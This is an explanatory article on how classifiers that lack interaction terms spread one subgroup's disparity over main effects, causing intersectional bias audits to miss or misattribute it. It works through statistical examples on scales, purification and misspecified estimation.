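# Model misspecification as a cause of missed intersectional bias in classifiers

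## Classifiers, subgroups and bias audits

A classifier is a computer model that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a borrower defaulting, a patient returning to hospital or the police arresting a defendant again. Organisations act on these estimates, and auditors check whether the results differ between groups such as women and men. The check can fail if a disparity affects only Black women and the classifier has one term for sex and one for race, but none for the two together. Such a classifier cannot represent the disparity. Training instead produces a weaker effect for all women and another for all Black people, so an auditor who examines the output may overlook the disparity, underestimate it or attribute it to the wrong people. In *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023)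 deliberately produced this failure in data on Florida defendants, with white women as the affected subgroup. They called the classifier misspecified, which in statistics means that its form cannot represent the true relation, however much data it receives.

### Attributes and cells

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that an audit uses to compare people. An intersectional subgroup is a group of people who share the same value for each of two or more protected attributes. The word "intersectional" comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued that the discrimination Black women face cannot be understood as race discrimination or sex discrimination alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to Crenshaw's wording, "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", because it sets a quantitative test. The subgroup's experience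 has to exceed the sum of the two parts, not just each part separately.

Statisticians also call such a subgroup a cell, since it fills one cell of a table. Take an invented population of 1,000 people:

| Subgroup | People | Positive outcomes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Black men | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| White women | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| White men | 400 | 80 | 20% |

"Positive" here means only that the event occurred. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in the textbook chapter *Classification* that this usage often causes confusion, because the "positive" event in lending is commonly a default, while in hiring it is something the applicant wants.

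Black men, white men and white women all have a rate of 20%, while Black women have a higher rate. Sorting the same people by one attribute at a time obscures this. The rate is 27.5% for women against 20% for men, and 30% for Black people against 20% for white people. A reader who saw only those four figures would infer moderate sex and race differences, and would wrongly suppose that Black men have a higher rate than white men.

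### Odds, main effects and product terms

Most classifiers compute a score, usually a predicted probability, and then compare it with a threshold. For example, a lender might refuse everyone whose predicted probability of default exceeds 30%. As Barocas and colleagues explain, the best possible score works like a lookup table that gives, for each combination of recorded characteristics, the share of people with that combination who had the outcome. If a classifier used only sex and race, the ideal lookup table would be the last column above. With dozens of characteristics, there are so many combinations that most contain nobody, and a formula has to replace the table.

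Logistic regression is one of the simplest and most common of these formulas. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a probability of 50% gives odds of 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, is −1.39 in the first case and 0 in the second. Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so a model can add contributions together on that scale without ever producing an impossible probability:

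log-odds = b₀ + b₁ × female + b₂ × Black

Here "female" equals 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and "Black" is coded the same way. The log-odds for white men are b₀, being a woman adds b₁, and being Black adds b₂. These two additions are called main effects because each depends on only one attribute, and a model built only from such terms is additive. Raising e (about 2.72) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds differ between the two groups being compared. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* (Sidebotham and Jones, 2026), a primer for clinicians, explains this conversion.

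The product term b₃ × female × Black adds a separate adjustment for Black women, because female × Black equals 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. With this term, the formula reproduces the invented population exactly when b₀ is −1.39, both main effects are zero, and b₃ is 1.39, which multiplies the odds for Black women by four.

Without the product term, no choice of coefficients can match the rates of all four groups. White men have a rate of 20%, so b₀ must be −1.39. White women and Black men have the same rate, so b₁ and b₂ must both be zero. The formula then gives Black women a rate of 20% as well, which is 30 points too low. Raising b₁ or b₂ to correct this would make the prediction too high for white women or Black men. When the model is fitted to all 1,000 people, its predictions are too low for Black women and too high for white women and Black men.

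Main effects in a regression commonly take up the influence of something the model omits. In a simulated dataset of 200 adults, Sidebotham and Jones first model weight by sex alone and find that men are 12.7 kg heavier than women. When they add height, the difference falls to 9.8 kg, so nearly 3 kg of the apparent sex effect came from men being taller. When the model omits a product term, the main effects take up the subgroup's effect in a similar way, which is called absorption.

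Analysts often leave out product terms because they are following good practice. In the same simulated data, the slope of weight on height differs somewhat between men and women. The product term for height and sex has a p-value of 0.12, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 12% of the time if there were no interaction. Sidebotham and Jones therefore leave the term out, following the rule that one should choose the simpler of two models that explain the data about equally well. This is sensible for predicting weight, but the same rule can discard a real effect in a small subgroup because there are too few people in it for the test to detect the effect.

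### Misspecified, or short of data

A model may also be wrong about a subgroup because it was trained on too few of its members. If the 100 Black women in the table are a sample from a larger population, their 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either side from chance alone. With 1,000 Black women, the margin shrinks to about three points. An additive model's error for Black women does not shrink in this way, because extra records only make its estimate of the same wrong compromise more precise. Sidebotham and Jones recommend larger samples and more explanatory variables for a model that fits poorly. When the problem is a missing product term, only the second remedy helps.

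Real audits quickly run short of data. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It contained 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 subgroups by gender, age and race or ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten members. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes how, as subgroups become finer, the statistical uncertainty of each estimated disparity grows larger than the disparity itself. Adding a product term for every combination of attributes removes the misspecification, but each new coefficient is then estimated from only a handful of people.

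### What an audit compares

A single-attribute audit compares groups defined by one protected attribute at a time, for instance women with men and then, separately, Black people with white people. An intersectional audit compares the cells formed by combining attributes, such as Black women and white men. Rahul and colleagues report that most audits of language models still examine one identity at a time. Such audits can miss large disparities. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) reports models whose errors differed only slightly by race but much more by sex. An audit by race alone would miss the larger disparity, which could arise without any interaction between race and sex. Checking cells one by one can also miss bias, because the number of possible subgroups grows rapidly as attributes are added. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) gives this as the reason why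 auditors who test subgroups chosen in advance cannot be sure that no other subgroup is harmed.

Whichever groups auditors choose, they also have to choose what to compare.

Comparing decision rates, meaning the share of each group that the classifier selects, flags or refuses, requires the least information. It needs only the decisions and the group labels, not outcome data. New York City requires this kind of audit for automated hiring tools. The section *Bias Audit* (2023) of the Rules of the City of New York requires an auditor to calculate selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by their combinations. The auditor must also calculate impact ratios, which divide each category's rate by the highest rate. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), describes these calculations as a minimum. None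 of them measures how well the people selected later did the job.

The rules include invented examples that show what the combinations add. In one, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives a high score to 44.7% of women and 41.7% of Asian applicants, but to only 25% of Asian women (3 of 12) and 58.3% of Asian men. With so few people, the gap could easily be due to chance. In a larger example with 2,571 applicants, Native American or Alaska Native women have the lowest selection rate, with 7 of 17 selected. They make up 0.7% of the applicants. The rules allow an auditor to leave any category below 2% out of the impact ratios, provided that the summary justifies the exclusion and still reports the category's size and selection rate.

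A classifier's error rates can be calculated only when outcomes are known. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the classifier marked as positive, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it missed. Herlihy and colleagues give the example of a hospital that refers high-risk patients to extra care after discharge. The hospital can calculate a subgroup's referral rate from the scores alone, but it can calculate the false negative rate only once it knows who was readmitted within 30 days. The false negative rate is also based on fewer people than the whole subgroup, because only those who had the outcome count towards it. In the invented population, that is 50 of the 100 Black women.

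Calibration compares predicted probabilities with outcomes. A score is calibrated within a group if about 30% of the members given a predicted probability of 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. Checking it also requires outcome data. A rougher check compares a group's average prediction with its observed outcome rate.

These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier. A classifier that reproduces the table perfectly predicts 50% for Black women and 20% for everyone else. If it marks as positive anyone above 40%, it marks every Black woman and nobody else. Its decision rate and false positive rate are then both 100% for Black women and 0% for everyone else, although its calibration is exact in all four cells. A second classifier that predicts the population average of 23% for everybody marks nobody at the same threshold. Its decision rates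 and error rates are equal in every cell, yet its prediction for Black women is 27 points too low. An auditor comparing decisions or errors would object to the accurate classifier and approve the one that missed the disparity. There may be good grounds for objecting to the accurate one, depending on what the decision does to people. But to find out whether a classifier misfits a subgroup, an auditor has to compare its predictions with that subgroup's outcomes.

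Classifiers are often well calibrated without any special effort. Barocas and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on census data and found it close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women. They note that the ideal score is calibrated for every group definable from the recorded characteristics. A misspecified model lacks that guarantee, so good calibration by race and by sex separately does not show that it is well calibrated for each combination of the two.

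### Where the error can enter

Between the population and the auditor's report, the training data can be biased, the classifier's predictions can be wrong, and the auditor's own model can be misspecified.

The training data may misrepresent the population. In the invented table, the 50% for Black women might be accurate, but it could also come from record-keeping that captured positive cases among them four times as readily as negative ones, which would make a true rate of 20% appear as 50%. Ravishankar and colleagues call this distortion differential sampling bias and write Δ for the factor by which it multiplies the odds, here 4. They give the example of marijuana arrests in the United States, where policing practices led to far more arrests of Black people despite similar rates of use. A classifier flexible enough to match such records exactly will reproduce the distortion, so the resulting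 error does not come from a term missing from the model.

A classifier can be wrong even when its training data are sound, for example because the model lacks a product term. The data and the model can also both be at fault. In the Florida experiment, the data were distorted for only one subgroup, but the predictions had a weaker distortion that also affected people outside that subgroup.

Auditors often fit a model to the classifier's results, and that model can lack the product term too. Suppose an auditor takes the accurate classifier from above, which predicts 50% for Black women and 20% for everyone else, and summarises its predictions with one effect for sex and one for race. The summary will show a moderate disadvantage or advantage for each attribute, although the classifier treats white women exactly as it treats white men. Herlihy and colleagues guard against this by including every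 combination of attributes in the auditor's regression, with a penalty that restrains estimates based on few people. Rahul and colleagues deliberately leave the combinations out. They use the additive model as a baseline for what to expect if the attributes' separate effects simply add up, then examine how far each subgroup's actual results depart from it. An additive model misleads an auditor who treats its coefficients as a complete description of the classifier's results.

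Such mistakes may not show in the audit's output. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure for medical risk models on synthetic data in which they knew the cause of every disparity. One component, meant to identify that cause, was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of columns to examine, it identified none of 48 cases in which the model itself caused the disparity, and it gave no warning. They observe that a clean result may mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor tested the wrong features, or that the subgroup was too small for the test to detect one, and that the printed output is the same in each case.

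## What counts as an interaction, and on which scale

An interaction is the amount by which a subgroup's rate departs from what the separate effects of its attributes predict. Measuring it requires a rule for combining those effects, and different rules can give different answers for the same four subgroup rates.

### The interaction contrast

Two attributes with two values each produce four rates. Let p₁₁ be the rate for Black women, p₁₀ for white women, p₀₁ for Black men and p₀₀ for white men. If being a woman and being Black each changed the rate by a fixed amount, the rate for Black women would be that of white men plus both changes: p₀₀ + (p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (p₀₁ − p₀₀). Subtracting this prediction from their actual rate leaves

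p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, call this the standard interaction contrast on the additive scale. For the invented population of 1,000 people, it is 50 − 20 − 20 + 20, or 30 percentage points. The contrast also measures how much the gap between groups on one attribute depends on the other attribute. In that population, women's rate exceeds men's by 30 points among Black people and equals it among white people, so the gaps differ by 30 points. Changing the reference group can reverse the contrast's sign but cannot change its size.

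A subgroup can fare worse than groups with only one of its attributes, even when the attributes don't interact. If the rates are 10% for white men, 20% for white women, 20% for Black men and 30% for Black women, Black women have the highest rate but the contrast is zero. Rahul and colleagues point out that audits of language models commonly report an intersectional effect whenever a combination fares worse than each attribute alone, which additive effects are enough to produce. In their illustration, being a woman raises a model's anxiety rating by three points, and being Muslim raises its depression rating by four. On a graph with the two ratings as axes, a Muslim woman is five points from the reference (3² + 4² = 5²), which is further than either identity alone would put her, even though the two effects are purely additive.

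### Three scales, three answers

The contrast adds and subtracts probabilities. A logistic regression adds log-odds instead, which amounts to multiplying odds, and epidemiologists often multiply ratios of risks. Suppose again that white men have a rate of 10% and that white women and Black men each have 20%. The rate for Black women that means "no interaction" depends on the scale:

| Scale | Calculation | Rate for Black women with no interaction |
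|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% + 20% − 10% | 30% |
| Log-odds | odds of 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.111 = 0.5625 | 36% |
| Ratio | 20% × 20% / 10% | 40% |

If the actual rate for the group with both attributes is 36%, a logistic regression with no product term reproduces all four rates exactly, with an intercept of −2.20 and a main effect of 0.81 for each attribute. An auditor who applies the additive contrast to this classifier's predictions will find a positive interaction of six percentage points. An auditor who works with ratios will find a negative one, since 36% is less than the 40% expected if the ratios multiply. Neither result is evidence that the classifier is missing a product term.

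The opposite mistake is also possible. If the actual rate is 30%, the probabilities are additive and the contrast is zero, but the logistic regression needs a product term of −0.27 and is misspecified without it.

The same thing happens in real data. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) gives lung cancer risks from a study of smoking and asbestos: 0.11% for people exposed to neither, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.5% for both. The risk for people exposed to both is about three percentage points higher than it would be if the separate effects simply added. On the ratio scale, smoking multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos by 6.1, which would give a factor of about 52 for the two together. The actual factor is 41, so the joint effect is smaller than the product. The tutorial also states that if both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of these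 two scales. Saying that two attributes interact, without naming the scale, therefore conveys little more than that both affect the outcome.

The tutorial recommends always examining the probability (additive) scale because it shows how many people are affected. Suppose a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both, so there is no interaction on that scale, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. Ratios and odds are more convenient because standard software prints a logistic product term automatically, and convenience seems to determine which scale researchers report. In a sample of 75 epidemiological studies that the tutorial cites, 61% assessed whether an effect differed between groups, but only one reported a measure on the additive scale. The tutorial recommends reporting both scales.

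The right scale for an audit depends on the question. An auditor checking whether a logistic classifier lacks an interaction term should use log-odds, because the classifier adds its terms on that scale. Probabilities are the right scale for estimating how many additional Black women a lender refuses.

### Interactions that no change of scale removes

Some interactions do not depend on this choice. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, revive a distinction that the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus drew in 1978. An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it vanish. This is possible because equal steps on one scale can be unequal on another. Over 100 km, for example, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 saves about 14. An interaction is nonremovable if it crosses over, meaning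 that one attribute's effect changes direction depending on the other attribute, because no order-preserving change of scale can turn an increase into a decrease.

*Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (Kong, 2022) quotes an example of a classifier of this kind, devised by the computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues. It marks every Black man and every white woman as positive, and nobody else. If the four cells are equally large, half of men, half of women, half of Black people and half of white people are marked positive, so an audit by one attribute at a time finds no gap. The contrast is 0 − 100 − 100 + 0, or −200 points, the most extreme value possible.

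The invented population lies on the boundary between the two kinds. Its three rates of 20% stay equal under any change of scale, and the 50% rate stays above them, so the interaction survives. If the rates for white women and Black men were 21%, however, a sufficiently contrived scale would remove it. A disparity confined to one subgroup is therefore an interaction that survives any change of scale, but only if the other three rates are exactly equal. Wagenmakers and colleagues add a category to Loftus's scheme for interactions on this boundary.

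The distinction matters more in large datasets. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, notes that any non-linear change of scale will induce interactions in additive data, and that these can be detected given enough records. Rounding answers to a few categories can also create interactions. An auditor with millions of predictions should therefore expect to find statistically significant interactions, many of which will disappear on another scale.

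### Where the effect sits

Even on a fixed scale, a model's coefficients do not determine how much of a disparity to attribute to sex, to race or to their combination. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) shows this with three logical operations that seem to combine two yes-or-no variables in different ways. AND is 1 only if both variables are 1, OR is 1 if at least one is, and XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 if exactly one is.

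Now let X be +1 when the two variables differ and −1 when they match. Then

AND = 0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) − 0.25X

OR = 0.75 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + 0.25X

XOR is 0.5 + 0.5X, with no main effects. All three contain the interaction pattern X, with a different sign or size. The product term that a regression uses for Black women is an AND, which consists mostly of main effects when written this way.

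Lengerich and colleagues propose a standard form, which they call purified. An interaction is pure if it contains nothing that single-attribute terms could have represented, so its average is zero within every value of each attribute, such as among women or among Black people. Their algorithm subtracts the average of each row and column from the interaction table, adds it to the corresponding main effect, and repeats until every average is zero. This doesn't change the model's predictions. The result is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition, which is unique for a given population.

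The averages depend on how many people are in each cell, and so, therefore, do the main effects. Applied to the invented population's rates, the procedure gives the following values in percentage points:

| Description | Women minus men | Black minus white | Interaction for Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product term in 0/1 coding | 0 | 0 | +30 |
| Purified, four cells of equal size | 15 | 15 | +7.5 |
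| Purified, actual cell sizes | 8.4 | 10.8 | +14.4 |

Only the four rates and the interaction contrast of 30 points are the same in every row. The sex effect can be 8.4 points or zero, depending on the description chosen. In the purified versions, the other cells have interaction values too. With the actual cell sizes, these are −7.2 for Black men, −4.8 for white women and +3.6 for white men. An additive model fitted by least squares would keep the main effects in the last row and lose the interaction.

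Lengerich and colleagues found that the choice matters in practice when they examined COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending used in US bail decisions. They trained models with pairwise interactions on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict either reoffending or the score itself. Purification changed the main effects considerably. They report that the size of the effects, and occasionally the sign, depended on the population they assumed when purifying. They conclude that nobody should interpret such effects without stating the population.

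Purification does not determine which scale to use. The product of two positive quantities contains a pure interaction, but its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, so it contains none.

### Four types of discrimination

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, sort discrimination into types using the interaction contrast and the two gaps that a single-attribute audit would report, between women and men and between Black and white people. To see how existing fairness metrics respond, they generated synthetic loan decisions, with 10,000 records for each type and 10,000 with no bias. Sex and race are independent in these data, and each value has a probability of one half. Income, savings and other financial characteristics also influence the decision.

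| Type | Single-attribute gaps | Contrast | Coefficients for sex, race and product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | One is nonzero | Zero | 2.00, 0, 0 |
| Multiple | Both are nonzero | Zero | 0.85, 0.90, 0 |
| Intersectional | Both are zero | Nonzero | 0, 0, 2.00 |
| Compounded | Both are nonzero | Nonzero | 1.00, 0.90, 1.18 |

Kanubala and Valera's "intersectional" data do not fit the definition, and under their own table the data count as compounded. They code each attribute as 0 or 1, so a product term on its own changes the outcome only for Black women. If it changes Black women's approval rate by d points, the average for all women moves by d/2, because half of them are Black, and the average for all Black people also moves by d/2. The gender and race gaps are both zero only if d is zero, and then there is no interaction.

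The definition is also narrower than it appears, because it requires the gaps for race and gender both to be zero. With four equal cells, this happens only if Black women have the same rate as white men, and white women the same rate as Black men. Coefficients of −1, −1 and 2 would produce this pattern, as does Kearns's classifier. A disparity that affects only Black women can never qualify, although it is the standard example of intersectional discrimination. Kanubala and Valera's own example has the same problem. They cite a hiring study in which Turkish women received fewer interview invitations than women with German-sounding names, and Turkish women in headscarves received fewer still. Ethnicity evidently made a difference by itself, so the gap for ethnicity is not zero.

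The "multiple" data probably don't meet their definition either, because the definition requires probabilities to add, while the coefficients add inside a non-linear function. With a logistic function and a baseline approval rate of 50%, coefficients of 0.85 and 0.90 would give a contrast of about −6 points.

Lengerich and colleagues found a similar problem in earlier work that tested whether random forests detect interactions between genetic variants. The "interaction only" data in that work had a single 0/1 product term with a coefficient of 1. In purified form, this term has main effects of 0.5 each and an interaction of only 0.25.

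### What the metrics measured

Kanubala and Valera first applied four metrics to the loan decisions. Demographic disparity is one minus the ratio of the lowest cell rate to the highest. Slift compares a cell's rate with another cell's rate, and elift compares it with the overall rate. Subgroup unfairness multiplies a cell's distance from the overall rate by the cell's share of the population. Scores were lowest for the unbiased data and rose in order through the single-axis, intersectional, multiple and compounded data. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the metrics respond more strongly to additive effects than to interactions.

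That ranking is weak evidence. The "intersectional" data also contained single-attribute gaps, so the comparison did not test a pure interaction against purely additive effects. The scenarios also differed in strength. The coefficients that apply to Black women sum to 3.08 in the compounded data, 1.75 in the multiple data and 2.00 in the intersectional data. This difference alone could explain why the compounded data scored highest. Kanubala and Valera drew each dataset only once, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary by chance. They also rescaled each metric so that its lowest value across the scenarios became zero and its highest became one. They present the near-zero scores for the unbiased data as evidence of good calibration, but those scores follow largely from the rescaling.

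Their other conclusion, that the metrics do not distinguish additive effects from interactions, is much better founded. Every score rose steadily when they strengthened the additive effects with no product term, and also when they strengthened the product term alone. Arithmetic confirms this conclusion for demographic disparity. Rates of 10%, 20%, 20% and 30% have a contrast of zero, and rates of 10%, 10%, 10% and 30% have a contrast of 20 points, but the metric is 1 − 10/30, or 0.67, for both. It measures how unequal the cells are, which an auditor may well want to know, but it does not predict what separate effects would produce.

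Kanubala and Valera also trained a logistic regression on each dataset and applied eight metrics to its predictions. In the multiple and compounded scenarios, most scores were higher than in the original data, which they interpret as the classifier amplifying bias. Accuracy was about 94% throughout. They take this as confirmation that poor fit did not cause the disparities, but overall accuracy cannot confirm that because it averages over all four cells.

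### Crenshaw's claim and the product term

Some scholars object that this arithmetic does not capture intersectionality. Kong argues that the theory concerns how racism and sexism work together as structures, whereas computer scientists have reduced it to combinations of columns in a dataset. On this view, Black women are oppressed because of the structures that make race and gender significant, and splitting the data into smaller groups does not examine those structures. The systematic review *Intersectionality in quantitative research* records a similar concern that the theory loses its complexity and its focus on power as it moves between disciplines.

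One version of the objection is that if sexism and racism shape each other, there may be no separate "effect of being a woman" to enter into a sum, yet the contrast treats the gap between white women and white men as that effect. *Intersectional inequalities in COVID-19 hospitalisation and mortality*, a study of Swedish adults, traces intersectionality to a critique of frameworks that treated discrimination as a single dimension or an additive combination of several. The phrase "greater than the sum" also does not specify a scale. If the rates are 10% for white men, 20% for white women and for Black men, and 36% for Black women, Black women's disadvantage exceeds the sum in probabilities and equals it in log-odds. Crenshaw's argument concerns law and experience, and gives no reason to prefer either scale.

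Researchers who measure intersectionality as a statistical interaction usually make only a limited claim for the measure. Rahul and colleagues, for example, define intersectionality as an interaction on the additive scale but call this a working definition rather than the theory's own. On this definition, the interaction contrast tests for one observable consequence that the theory leads us to expect in many settings, and it can give a clear result. Kong cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's test of three commercial face-analysis systems, whose error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for Black women, 0.7% to 12.0% for Black men, 1.7% to 7.1% for white women and 0.0% to 0.3% for white men. The contrast is Black women's error rate minus the rates for Black men and white women, plus the rate for white men. Even the least favourable combination of these figures, 20.8 − 12.0 − 7.1 + 0.0, is positive,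 so in all three systems Black women's error rate exceeded white men's rate plus the separate gaps for race and gender. The figures do not show why this happened, but Kong's explanation starts from who collects the training images, who works at technology companies and what both groups regard as a typical face.

A contrast of zero is equally limited as evidence of fairness. Kong imagines a philosophy department that admits a third of applicants from every group, taking 10 of 30 white men and one of three Black women. There is no interaction, but the department reproduces the shortage of Black women that discouraged them from applying. The contrast also requires a recorded rate for every cell. Kong describes airport body scanners that require the operator to select "male" or "female" and then flag a nonbinary traveller's body as anomalous under either setting. Such a system has no cell for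 nonbinary people, so an auditor cannot compute the contrast for them.

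## How an additive model spreads one subgroup's effect over main effects

An additive model cannot match all four rates in the invented population, but training still gives it specific coefficients. Their values depend on the size of the disparity, the number of people in each cell and the fitting method.

### The best approximation a wrong model allows

Analysts usually fit a logistic regression by maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. If the model's form is right, the estimates approach the true coefficients as the data grow. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982) deals with models whose form is wrong. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Huber in 1967 and White in 1982 with proving that, under suitable technical conditions, the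 estimates for such models approach the coefficients that bring the model closest to the truth.

The closest model is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to the probability the model gives it, averaged over the population. It is zero only if the model's probabilities are all correct. Because it averages over people, an error affecting 400 people counts four times as much as the same error affecting 100.

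*The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the closest coefficients pseudo-true and says the fitting procedure actually targets them. *Performance Bounds* considers maximum likelihood a reasonable choice even when the model may be wrong, because no other coefficients bring the model closer to the truth. *The Statistical Compass* warns that the result can be dangerous if the analyst wanted to know something else. This warning applies to an auditor who wants the rate for Black women.

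Least squares, which minimises the average squared gap between predictions and outcomes, gives simpler formulas. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that the errors of the best linear approximation must average to zero when multiplied by any variable in the model. If one variable is 1 for women and 0 for men, and another is 1 for Black people and 0 for white people, the errors therefore average to zero among women and among Black people. The intercept makes them average to zero over the whole population too, so they also average to zero among men and among white people.

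### One subgroup's effect under least squares

Suppose that everyone has the same rate except Black women, whose rate is higher by γ. Let p be the share of women and q the share of Black people, and suppose for now that sex and race are independent, so that Black women make up a share pq. The true rate is the baseline plus γ × female × Black. Simple algebra splits the product into four terms:

female × Black = −pq + q × female + p × Black + (female − p)(Black − q)

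An additive model can represent the first three terms. The last one averages zero among women, men, Black people and white people alike, so least squares drops it. The fitted model is

rate = baseline − γpq + γq × female + γp × Black

The coefficient for race depends on the share of women, because a share p of Black people are women, which raises the average rate for Black people by γp. The coefficient for sex likewise depends on the share of Black people.

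The prediction for Black women exceeds the baseline by γ(p + q − pq) and falls short of their true rate by γ(1 − p)(1 − q). Predictions are also too high by γp(1 − q) for Black men and by γq(1 − p) for white women, and too low by γpq for white men. For a disparity of 30 percentage points, the formulas give these values:

| Share of women | Share of Black people | Coefficient for sex | Coefficient for race | Increase predicted for Black women | Increase missed |
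|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 15 | 15 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 3 | 15 | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 3 | 3 | 5.7 | 24.3 |

In the middle row, race appears to matter five times as much as sex, although the disparity requires both attributes equally. The model's predictions for Black men in that row are 13.5 points too high, an error as large as the one for Black women. In the last row, which might describe the staff of an engineering firm, the model misses most of the disparity.

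The additive model's coefficients therefore depend on the population's makeup as well as on each subgroup's rate. Suppose half the residents of two cities are women, and Black women's rate is 30 points above everyone else's. If 5% of residents are Black in one city and 50% in the other, the coefficient for sex is 1.5 points in the first and 15 in the second. A model with the product term would have the same coefficients in both. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a regression as misspecified if its coefficients depend on the distribution of the explanatory variables.

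Misspecification can also distort the reported margins of error. Buja and colleagues compared ordinary standard errors with White's "sandwich" version, which does not assume that the model is right, in data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The standard error for the percentage of industrial property rose from 0.32 to 0.59 with the sandwich version, and an association that had seemed clear became unconvincing. The sandwich version corrects the uncertainty around the pseudo-true coefficient but not the coefficient itself. In the two cities, it would give a valid margin of error for a sex effect that white women do not experience.

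### Errors with alternating signs

Sex and race are not quite independent in the invented population, which has 100 Black women rather than the 120 that independence would imply. A more general formula works for any four cell shares w.

A cell's residual is its observed rate minus its predicted rate. When each residual is multiplied by its cell's share, w, the products must sum to zero within each sex and within each race. If the product for Black women is k, it must be −k for Black men and for white women, and k for white men. Dividing each product by that cell's w gives residuals of +k/w for Black women and white men, and −k/w for Black men and white women.

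The additive predictions have an interaction contrast of zero, so the residuals must contain the whole contrast γ of the true rates. Hence

k = γ / Σ(1/w)

where the sum runs over the four cells. In the invented population the shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so Σ(1/w) is 10 + 5 + 3.33 + 2.5, or 20.83, and k is 30/20.83, or 1.44 points. The residuals are therefore the same as the purified interaction values calculated earlier for these cell sizes, and the largest is the +14.4 points for Black women.

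Despite that match, absorption still occurs in the sense used here, which concerns the model's predictions and does not depend on the coding. Kowal (2024), in *Facilitating heterogeneous effect estimation via statistically efficient categorical modifiers*, recommends this purified form for interactions of race and sex, and proves that the least-squares main effects are then the same with and without the interaction terms. In this form, the sex effect of 8.4 points and the race effect of 10.8 are population averages, and both are correct. In the 0/1 coding that most statistical software uses by default, adding the product term reduces both to zero. But the two codings give the same predictions, and without the interaction, both predict 35.6% for Black women, whose rate is 50%.

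Because each residual is k divided by the cell's share, the smallest cell always has the largest error, even when a different cell has the unusual rate. If white men had a rate of 50% and everyone else 20%, the contrast would still be +30 points and the residuals would be unchanged. The model would then predict 5.6% for Black women, the smallest cell, whose true rate is 20%. If white women had the 50% rate instead, the contrast would be −30 points, the residuals would change sign, and the model would predict 34.4% for Black women.

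Such errors have little effect on overall measures of fit. In the invented population, the mean squared error is 0.169 for a model that reproduces all four rates and 0.173 for the additive least-squares model.

Mikucka, Sarracino and Dubrow (2015), in *Costs and Benefits of Including or Omitting Interaction Terms*, measured this loss in simulations prompted by research on intersectionality. For pairs of yes-or-no variables, they distributed 2,000 people over the four cells in nine ways. For each arrangement, they drew the coefficients at random between −100 and 100, repeated this 10,000 times, and fitted models with and without the product term. With four equal cells, wrongly omitting the term lowered adjusted R², a measure of the share of variation a model explains, by a median of 3 percentage points. The formula above implies that each main effect was off by half the interaction, or about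 25 units on average. Wrongly including the term changed adjusted R² by less than 0.05 points in 99% of cases. They also found that omitting an interaction biased the coefficients most when both variables were yes-or-no, as sex and race are in these examples. However, their smallest cell had 200 people, so the simulation does not show that an unnecessary term is harmless when a subgroup has only six members.

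### The logistic version

Logistic regression satisfies a similar condition exactly. At the maximum of the likelihood, if you multiply each residual by the value of any variable in the model and add up the products over the training data, the sum is zero. Statisticians call these conditions, one for each variable, the score equations. The guide *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) points out that the predicted and observed totals therefore agree within every category that has its own indicator variable.

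With an intercept and indicators for women and Black people, the residuals must therefore sum to zero among women, men, Black people and white people. If the sum for Black women is K people, the four sums are

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +K | −K |
| White | −K | +K |

The pattern holds even if sex and race are correlated. It also holds if the model includes income, age or any other variable, because each added variable adds an equation without removing the others. Added variables can change K, however. If Black women's higher rate came entirely from lower incomes and the model represented income correctly, K would be close to zero.

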